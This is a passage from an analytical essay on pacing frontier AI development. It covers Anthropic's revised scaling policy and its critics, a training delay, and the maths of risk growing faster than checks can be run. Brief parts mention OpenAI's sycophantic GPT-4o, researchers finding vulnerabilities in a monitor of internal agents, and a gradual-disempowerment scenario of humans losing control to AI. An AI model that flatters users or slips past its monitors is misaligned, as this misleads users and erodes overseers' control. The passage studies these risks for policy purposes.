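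The political climate had also become less favourable to regulation, and a single company could not put some of the safeguards in place on its own. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND considered this level of security currently impossible and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

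Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting at Anthropic, thinks the company should never have seemed to promise that it would pause alone. Karnofsky's main argument is about a "grey zone" that begins when a company can no longer show that its models are safe and ends when it can convince other people that they are dangerous. This zone may be very wide. In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out that a model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Nine months later, after much more research, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

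Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped in the grey zone would look alarmist, while its rivals would carry on and probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. Karnofsky doesn't rule out that stopping alone could sometimes be right, but doubts that anyone can define in advance when it would be. Promises made years ahead may also tie a company to the wrong precautions. Karnofsky prefers targets that are ambitious but within reach, and gives the example of Anthropic's defences against "jailbreaks", ways of getting round a model's safeguards. The old policy helped to produce these defences because employees in many departments knew that the company had publicly committed to the goal.

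Karnofsky is probably right about how others would react to a pause based on unclear evidence. But a company that refuses to stop when the evidence is unclear will be taking steps without a strong argument that they are safe. For some dangers, the first conclusive evidence could be a catastrophe. The main reason to promise a pause in advance is that, when the time comes, the evidence will probably be unclear and the company will have a lot to lose by stopping.

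### What the critics said

Many of the critics did not want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who called the policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objected that the company should never have published it and should be held to account for breaking a promise. Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, and some added that they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

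Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argued that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. Anthropic had used its policy to answer critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict regulation. If the promise helped to keep stricter laws away, people were less protected once it was gone than if Anthropic had never made it.

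Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, partly agreed. Thomas considered the new policy an improvement, but conceded that the company and many of its staff had shown poor judgement in making the old commitments sound far firmer than they should have. Thomas disputed that the policy had weakened regulation, arguing that it was meant to test such rules in a company before they became law, and that the test had shown that nobody could set sensible thresholds years in advance.

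Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly before it had to choose between its promise and its business. But he points out that the exception is now much broader. The old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had already created a serious danger and Anthropic's own models would add little to it. Under the new policy, he argues, Anthropic might be the first to cross a threshold. He also expects the change to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, because the developer best known for such promises has said it can't keep them.

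The critics have the stronger case that outsiders cannot rely on a voluntary commitment. Anthropic wrote both the promise and the rules for changing it, and withdrew the promise before it led to a pause. Nobody outside the company can now identify a point at which it has to stop, though this doesn't prove that it will take reckless steps.

### Would it help if one company stopped?

Anthropic's defenders reply that stopping alone could make the world less safe. RogerDearnaley illustrates this with hypothetical numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the company's training delay. If AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well when Anthropic is first to build the most powerful systems, but only a 60 per cent chance when a rival is, Anthropic would do harm by leaving the race.

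If Anthropic in this example has a one in three chance of being first, its participation raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent, provided its rivals are equally careful whether or not it takes part. If they hurry because Anthropic is close behind or ahead of them, the chance of a good outcome when a rival is first falls. Once that chance is below 50 per cent, the overall chance is below 60, and Anthropic would do more good by leaving.

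Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field", but thinks a leading company can also start a "race to the top" on safety. When Anthropic hires someone partly because one of its safety practices attracted them, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but doubts that it justifies the risk, because Anthropic leads its rivals towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's own practices far from adequate.

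People often compare this situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slow down. Karnofsky rejected the comparison in February 2026, arguing that some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity and might not want a general slowdown. If he is right, only rules that bind every company will help, because setting an example won't persuade those companies to slow down.

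Some later evidence points the other way. On 12 September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who lead or helped to found his main American competitors, publicly agreed the same day. However, agreeing did not require any of them to give anything up.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. The delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, announced in November, is the closest it has come to doing so.

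Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only eleven days, rose by almost 16 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, though there may have been other reasons for the rise.

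Anthropic's delay of one training run will probably have little effect on AI progress. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company can use any new discoveries when the run begins.

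The delay's main purpose was to improve security and alignment before the next step, and six weeks of work on securing the weights may be very valuable if it prevents an irreversible theft. But the delay gives the rest of society hardly any extra time to prepare.

Another of Anthropic's measures may slow progress more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental 14-day wait after the company trains each model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait has more effect than the longer training delay because it repeats with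 every new model.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers Anthropic's offer to slow down hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Anthropic is offering to slow to 85, when the only sensible thing to do is stop. A 14-day wait after each of six model generations would total only 12 weeks.

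Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a delay has changed a developer's plans. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Someone replies that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic has also begun to work with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as its employees and could check how the company uses the time.

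So far, developers have stopped briefly after an incident, as OpenAI did, and one has delayed a step as a precaution. None has given up its place in the race because it could not show that its next model was safe. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's earlier temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

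### Slowing down together

If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose its place to the others. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports Anthropic's view that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could credibly show they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the article, doubted that Anthropic was sincere and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

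Even companies that sincerely want to slow down may face legal risk if they agree to do so together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. They argue that Amodei's essay and the other leaders' public replies amounted to an agreement to slow down, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for these services.

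The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that the law forbids companies to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability." Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

The court may well decide that an essay and some approving replies are not an agreement. But even an unsuccessful suit could make companies more reluctant to discuss the pace of development with each other. If the plaintiffs are right about the law, a company can legally slow down only on its own, which is the option that hurts it most.

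Governments could provide a way round this. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies, or at least make it possible for them to talk. The only measure in his September plan that Anthropic committed to without waiting for anyone else was letting in the outside evaluators. They can report what the company is doing, but the plan does not give them the power to stop it.

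## What happens when the risk grows faster than the steps can be checked?

Outside evaluators need time to find a problem, and even a company willing to stop needs time to act on it. If the risk grows in the meantime, it may be several times larger before anyone corrects it.

Suppose a risk doubles every *T* months. If it is *R* today, it will be *R* × 2^(*t*/*T*) after *t* months. Let *D* be the feedback delay plus the response time, so that it covers the whole period from a harmful step to its correction. In that period, the risk grows by a factor of

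2^(*D*/*T*).

| Doubling time | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 months | 4 | 16 | 256 |

Halving the risk's doubling time or doubling the delay squares the factor by which the risk grows during the delay. If the delay is short enough, this growth hardly matters. OpenAI took about five days to notice and withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT‑4o, and a risk that doubled every 1.5 months would have grown by only 8 per cent in that time.

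If a risk doubles every 1.5 months and the delay is 6 months, people who want to keep the risk below some limit must act when it is only a sixteenth of that limit, on evidence that will usually look unimpressive.

A risk can grow without being urgent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, but the paper notes that existing safeguards may still leave an adequate margin. Suppose the risk today is one sixty-fourth of the limit, or six doublings below it. If it doubles every 3 months, it will reach the limit in 18 months. With a 6-month delay before a step can be corrected, people have 12 months before any new step would be too late to correct. If the risk doubles every 1.5 months instead, it will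 reach the limit in 9 months and they have only 3. Doubling the speed of growth therefore removes three-quarters of their time.

These calculations assume that the doubling time stays the same, that nobody acts until the delay ends, and that the correction then works completely. Real growth may be slower. A risk that rises by a fixed 2 units a month goes from 10 to 22 in six months, but in a later six months it goes only from 100 to 112. Many things grow exponentially for a while and then level off, as an epidemic does when it runs out of people to infect.

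Growth can also be faster than exponential. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit within 30 months. Something would have to slow the growth before then, but anyone who planned around the first doubling time would have far too little time to respond.

### Britain in March 2020

The British response to Covid-19 is a well-documented case of small steps against fast growth. People who died had usually caught the virus about three weeks earlier, and few people could get a test, so the government's data always reflected an earlier and smaller epidemic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, it was clear by 13 March 2020 that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated. On 16 March the government advised people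 to keep their distance and to isolate if they or someone in their household had symptoms, and on 23 March it imposed a mandatory lockdown.

Ten days therefore passed between recognising the scale of the problem and taking the strongest measure. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist whose team advised the government, told Parliament that infections had been doubling every three to four days before the restrictions. At that rate they would have grown six- to tenfold in ten days, though the advice of 16 March probably slowed the growth.

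The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Using modelling, it estimated that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The formula gives that reduction for a doubling time of just over a week. With Ferguson's figures, the formula gives 70 to 80 per cent, so the inquiry's estimate is reasonable only if people had already begun to slow the epidemic before the lockdown.

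The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's view that voluntary measures before 16 March might have avoided a lockdown altogether. In the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the chair accepts that the four UK governments had no alternative to a lockdown by 23 March, but adds that "it was through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice."

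An article in UnHerd (2025) calls the estimate of 23,000 deaths "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average. It also cites research suggesting that Britain's lockdowns increased deaths overall, once the deaths they caused are included.

The critics are right that the estimate depends on a model of something that never happened. If people were already avoiding each other by choice, a legal order would have added less, and an earlier one would have saved fewer lives. But an average over many lockdowns can't show what one would have done in a particular week of rapid growth. The dispute is mostly about how well compulsory lockdowns work. It doesn't affect the argument about timing, because whatever slowed the epidemic would have prevented more infections if it had started a week earlier.

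### How quickly is AI progress speeding up?

Nobody has a count of AI risk comparable to epidemiologists' counts of infections, and the nearest substitutes are measures of capability. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete at about 3.5 months among models released in 2025, half the original estimate of seven months. At the faster rate, the length would grow by a factor of 3.3 in six months, instead of 1.8. But this measure covers only coding, which AI companies particularly focus on, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

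If growth in effective compute, a broader measure of progress, rises from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, as in the illustration in Anthropic's policy, the old checks at every fourfold increase come due every 3.8 months instead of every 7.6. If each check took five months, the developer could finish one before the next was due at the slower rate, but not at the faster one.

If risk rose in proportion to effective compute, it would grow threefold during a six-month delay at the ordinary rate and ninefold at the doubled rate. We don't know that risk rises this way. Better safeguards could make it grow more slowly than effective compute, and one new ability could make it grow much faster.

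Anthropic may already be improving its models at close to the doubled rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR thought progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause.

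The published figures come mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. The best models have also nearly mastered a growing share of the tests in the index.

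Readers cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work.

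It also matters whether progress has sped up steadily or jumped once. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. If he is wrong, the doubling time may already have returned to what it was before the jump.

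I think a substantial acceleration is more likely than not, because METR had access to much more evidence than it could publish and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. I am much less sure of the exact factor, but even 1.4 would shorten the time between fourfold checks from 7.6 to 5.4 months.

### Will the acceleration continue?

To double the overall speed of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In the policy's illustration, training computation and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that pace means fitting two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computation still only triples, efficiency has to rise 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before.

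Cotra (2026) uses a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and puts the figure at two to three. Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If computation matters as much as labour and grows no faster than before, labour must speed up by the square of this figure, or four to nine times. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

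Better models could speed up the research that produces still better models, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. But if each new idea is harder to find, AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the present pace. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues against a runaway take-off.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's estimate to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecast changed so much in under three months that it is a poor basis for deciding how often to check.

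### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for what it calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic considers the threshold met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would have had without much help from AI, and if automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Including expected progress is sensible, because a company that waits to observe the doubling will respond late.

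In May, METR complained that Anthropic's earlier risk report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. The public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic wrote that it was plausible the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97.

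On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated in a share offering filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one about the direction of the company's research.

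METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic announced the crossing almost four months late. At the doubled rate in the policy's illustration, effective compute would have risen about fourfold by then, enough to require another check under the old rule.

The threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The policy commits the company to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and risk reports with outside review. These measures may help it notice danger sooner, but they don't directly slow the growth.

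### Shortening the delay

Developers can keep up with faster progress by scheduling a check after each set gain in capability instead of at set dates. Each check then covers the same amount of progress, even if automated research produces it in a few weeks.

A capability trigger works only if developers can measure capability, which Kinniment and colleagues found is getting harder. So it makes sense to also set a date, and run the check at whichever comes first. Developers must also wait for the result before going further, or unfinished checks will accumulate.

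Agreeing on the response in advance shortens the time between discovering a problem and correcting it. Suppose the risk doubles every 1.5 months, and a developer needs four months to discover a problem and two more to decide what to do about it. The risk will grow 16-fold before the correction. If the developer has already chosen the response and can carry it out in two weeks, the risk will grow 8-fold instead. The Covid inquiry criticised all four governments for failing to anticipate or plan ahead.

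Anthropic's experience suggests that companies find it hard to say years in advance what should trigger a drastic response, and may abandon a promised response when the time comes. Modest measures, such as closer monitoring or a short halt to wider access, are easier to agree on in advance. Anthropic suggests in its policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might trigger less demanding versions of its safeguards.

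AI could also speed up the checks. If progress doubles in speed and AI halves the whole delay, the two effects cancel out. For example, risk that doubles every 3 months grows fourfold during a 6-month delay, and risk that doubles every 1.5 months grows fourfold during a 3-month delay. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models.

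However, AI can't shorten some delays. A year-long study of students still takes a year, even if a model can read a million log entries overnight. If AI halves only four months of the six-month delay, the total falls to four months, and a risk that doubles every 1.5 months still grows more than sixfold in that time.

Automated checks can also miss things. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has repaired those that affected the system in use. A developer that relies on AI monitors to move faster needs people to test those monitors regularly by attacking them, which also takes time.

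### Slowing the growth

Slower development lengthens the doubling time, which has the same effect as shortening the delay by the same factor. With a delay of 6 months, lengthening the doubling time from 1.5 months to 3 reduces the growth before correction from 16-fold to fourfold. Slower development also helps with delays that nobody can shorten, such as the time a harm takes to appear.

A single pause, by contrast, slows growth only while it lasts. In the earlier example, people had only three months to take the last step they could correct. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would give them four and a half months if it stopped all growth, but research continues during a pause, so the real gain would be smaller. A single pause has a lasting effect only if people use it to improve safeguards or find problems faster. Pausing after every doubling would lengthen the doubling time itself. If each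 doubling took 1.5 months and developers then waited half a month, the doubling time would rise to 2 months and the factor would fall from 16 to 8.

Lifland and colleagues want much more than this, ideally a pause across the whole industry followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also favours a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. These proposals make most sense if each doubling takes less time than the last, since no fixed schedule of checks can then keep up.

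A government could also begin with a large measure, rather than build up to one in small steps, and relax it as evidence improves, as American regulators did with recombinant DNA. An epidemic that doubles every three and a half days quadruples in a week, so imposing the same restrictions a week earlier leaves far fewer people infected and may let the government lift them sooner. For AI, a government might limit the most capable models to monitored internal use, then widen access step by step.

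Knowing when to relax the rules is difficult. The biologists could test their worst fears in sealed laboratories, but regulators who prevent an AI system from being used may never learn that it was harmless. Companies that benefit from the restrictions may also lobby to keep them. One protection is to make a strict rule expire after a fixed period unless officials produce new evidence for it. This is dangerous if the rule expires before the evidence can arrive, so the period should allow enough time for it.

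### The cost of false alarms

Acting early means acting on weak evidence, and some alarms will be false. Suppose a warning has a 20 per cent chance of being genuine, and responding causes a loss of 10 units whenever it happens. If the warning is genuine, an immediate response limits the harm to 4 units. That harm doubles every *T* months, so waiting six months for confirmation multiplies it by 2^(6/*T*).

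If developers respond to every warning at once, they will waste 10 on each of the four in five that are false, or 8 per warning on average. If they wait, they avoid this waste but suffer more harm from the genuine ones:

| Doubling time | Average extra harm from waiting | Average waste from acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.8 | 8 | Wait |
| 3 months | 2.4 | 8 | Wait |
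| 1.5 months | 12 | 8 | Act at once |

A warning too weak to justify acting when the risk grows slowly can be strong enough when it grows fast. If the risk doubles every 1.5 months, acting at once is better than waiting as long as the warning has more than about a 14 per cent chance of being genuine.

Responding may do great harm, which both sides of the lockdown debate count in lives. A false alarm can also make people less willing to heed the next warning. OpenAI now describes its caution over GPT‑2 as excessive, and a company that had paused twice unnecessarily would have trouble persuading its staff and investors to accept a third pause.

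Many more false alarms are acceptable when each one wastes little. If an unnecessary response wasted 1 instead of 10, the average waste would be 0.8, and acting at once would be at least as good as waiting even with a doubling time of six months. This is a good reason to start closer monitoring on slight evidence and to require more evidence before halting development. For the same reason, Anthropic's acceleration threshold is easier to defend as a trigger for logging and outside review, which waste little if the forecast proves wrong, than as an automatic trigger for a long pause.

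## Can many acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable result?

Developers may check every step in time, find each one acceptable, and still end up in a situation they would never have agreed to. Small chances of disaster can add up over many steps. The baseline can also drift, because people who judge each step against the one before may gradually change what they accept.

### Fifty small steps

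Suppose each of fifty steps has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all fifty is 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance of disaster. Few people would approve a plan with that much risk, but if they decide on one step at a time, they only have to approve a 1 per cent risk each time.

Taking smaller steps doesn't solve this problem by itself. If a developer divides a step with a 1 per cent risk into ten steps with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, the total is still about 1 per cent. The smaller steps are safer only if people learn something between them and use it to reduce the remaining risk. If the first step has a 1 per cent risk, the total depends heavily on what happens to the risk after that:

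| Risk of each later step | Chance of disaster in 10 steps | Chance of disaster in 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower than the last | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| The same | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% higher than the last | 11.9% | 88.5% |

In the bottom row, each step is only slightly riskier than the one before, but the fiftieth has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Risks add up more slowly if they have a common cause. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a developer's whole method has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw would cause a disaster at the first step. Taking fifty steps is then no more dangerous than taking one.

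Drift can do damage even if no single step could cause a disaster. Suppose a regulator lets each new model be up to 2 per cent less safe than the last, perhaps because its tests can't detect a smaller difference. After fifty steps, as little as 36 per cent of the original safety may be left (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36), even though every model passed.

### A hip implant and its ancestors

American regulators have allowed this kind of chain in medicine since 1976. A company can sell many new devices without a clinical trial if they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, called the predicate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the criteria in *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023). The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety, and the new device must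 be as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market in the same way, so the chain can go back to devices on sale before 1976 that nobody had to test.

In July 2008, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that turns in a metal cup, without a clinical study. Wear between two metal surfaces can release tiny particles into the body. By 2010, the joint registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13 per cent of patients with this hip needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the product worldwide that year, after thousands of people had already received it.

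Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013). According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the chain ended in three metal hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat operations much more often than other patients, so the original baseline was unsafe. DePuy had also matched different features of the ASR XL to different predicates, and no earlier device had combined those features.

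One of the immediate predicates was almost as new as the ASR XL. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency cleared the ASR 300 cup on 30 January 2008, and DePuy Orthopaedics (2008) cited it in a summary dated 25 February. Those 26 days were too few to learn much from American patients because artificial hips take years to wear out, the kind of delayed effect Goodin and Waldner warned about. Australia's joint registry had already reported high rates of repeat surgery for ASR hips in 2007, according to a timeline in *Framing the failure of medical implants*.

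*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) describes how a series of small modifications can lead to a device that bears no resemblance to the one originally tested. It traces the Da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, through a network of 50 devices that included forceps, ultrasonic shears and machines for freezing tissue. A company can make a large change by combining familiar parts into a new kind of machine, even if each part has an acceptable predicate. But Lefkovich and Rothenberg also think that laboratory testing usually controls the risk from small changes, and the hip is an extreme case. Congress had always meant such high-risk implants to go through full approval, and had let them use the easier route only temporarily.

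That temporary arrangement lasted forty years. In 2001, an expert panel told the FDA that there was too little information to move metal-on-metal hips into a less strict category. The agency ended the arrangement for these hips in *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016), which gave manufacturers 90 days to apply for full approval or stop selling. No metal-on-metal total hip now has that approval in the United States, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. The agency also found that failed hips had worn more than the tests submitted before clearance had predicted.

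### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA had no rival product to compare with the space shuttle, so it relied on the shuttle's own record. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to reach them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recounts that in a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, and that NASA engineers called the design unacceptable. On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring. NASA and its contractor, Thiokol, kept the shuttle flying with the same joint design, and as they found more damage, they increased the amount they considered acceptable. In January 1986, a joint failed after Challenger launched in cold weather, and all seven people aboard died.

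The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Her *System Effects* explains why each decision seemed reasonable to the people who made it. The evidence of danger was mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Some of the evidence was weak, because an unusually bad result seemed to have an unusual cause. Eventually damage became so common that it seemed to show that the shuttle was working as expected. The 1981 burn was the deepest ever found on a main ring in that type of joint, so the later record could easily look like an improvement.

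The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch, but this was weak evidence that the risk was low. A vehicle with a 4 per cent chance of disaster on each flight would have a 38 per cent chance of completing 24 flights safely.

The Presidential Commission and Vaughan disagree about why nobody stopped the launches. The commission found that the people who approved the last launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings, and it thought they would probably have refused if they had known everything. Vaughan replies that the whole agency knew about the damage but had come to define it as safe. NASA's review before each flight had four levels and encouraged people to challenge one another. But the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for data and analysis, so they approved the drift instead of correcting it.

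If the commission was right, better reporting should have prevented a repeat. NASA improved its reporting, tracked faults over time and brought astronauts into management. Seventeen years after Challenger, it lost Columbia in much the same way, after years of accepting damage from foam that broke off during launch. This supports Vaughan, though not conclusively, because NASA never gave its new safety office the independent authority the commission had asked for. The safety staff at each space centre still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check.

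### Sensible decisions that leave people without influence

In AI, drift could affect a whole society as well as a series of models. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden jump in capabilities or any AI that seeks power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
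2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
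6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses serve people because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. A company that replaces some of its staff with cheaper AI acts sensibly, and a company that refuses may lose customers to competitors. If the workers' share fell by 2 per cent of its value each year, it would drop from 60 to 58.8 per cent of income in the first year, which few people would notice, and to 22 per cent after fifty years.

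States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and the same might be true of a government that relied on taxes from AI companies. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not need their consent. Culture has a similar safeguard, because when a community adopts very destructive ideas, it tends to fail and the ideas disappear too. If AI systems could keep those ideas going, that safeguard would be lost.

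Kulveit and colleagues also explain how an obvious solution to the economic problem could make the political one worse. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them.

Each step is reversible for a while, since a company can rehire the people it replaced and a government can put human officials back in charge of an office. But people may gradually lose the money, skills and political power they would need to reverse all the steps together. The watchdogs that Lindblom relied on cannot help if the harm is that people can no longer make anyone listen.

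*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts the usual picture of a single decisive catastrophe with smaller harms that build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually classify these harms as ethical or social risks rather than as threats to humanity's survival. In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, they include manipulation, weaker digital and biological security, mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. Each makes society less able to cope with the others, until society collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

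A developer's safety tests would not detect either process, because every model could behave as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore places much of the work of managing gradual loss of control outside the laboratory, in deciding how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

### Would people notice and push back?

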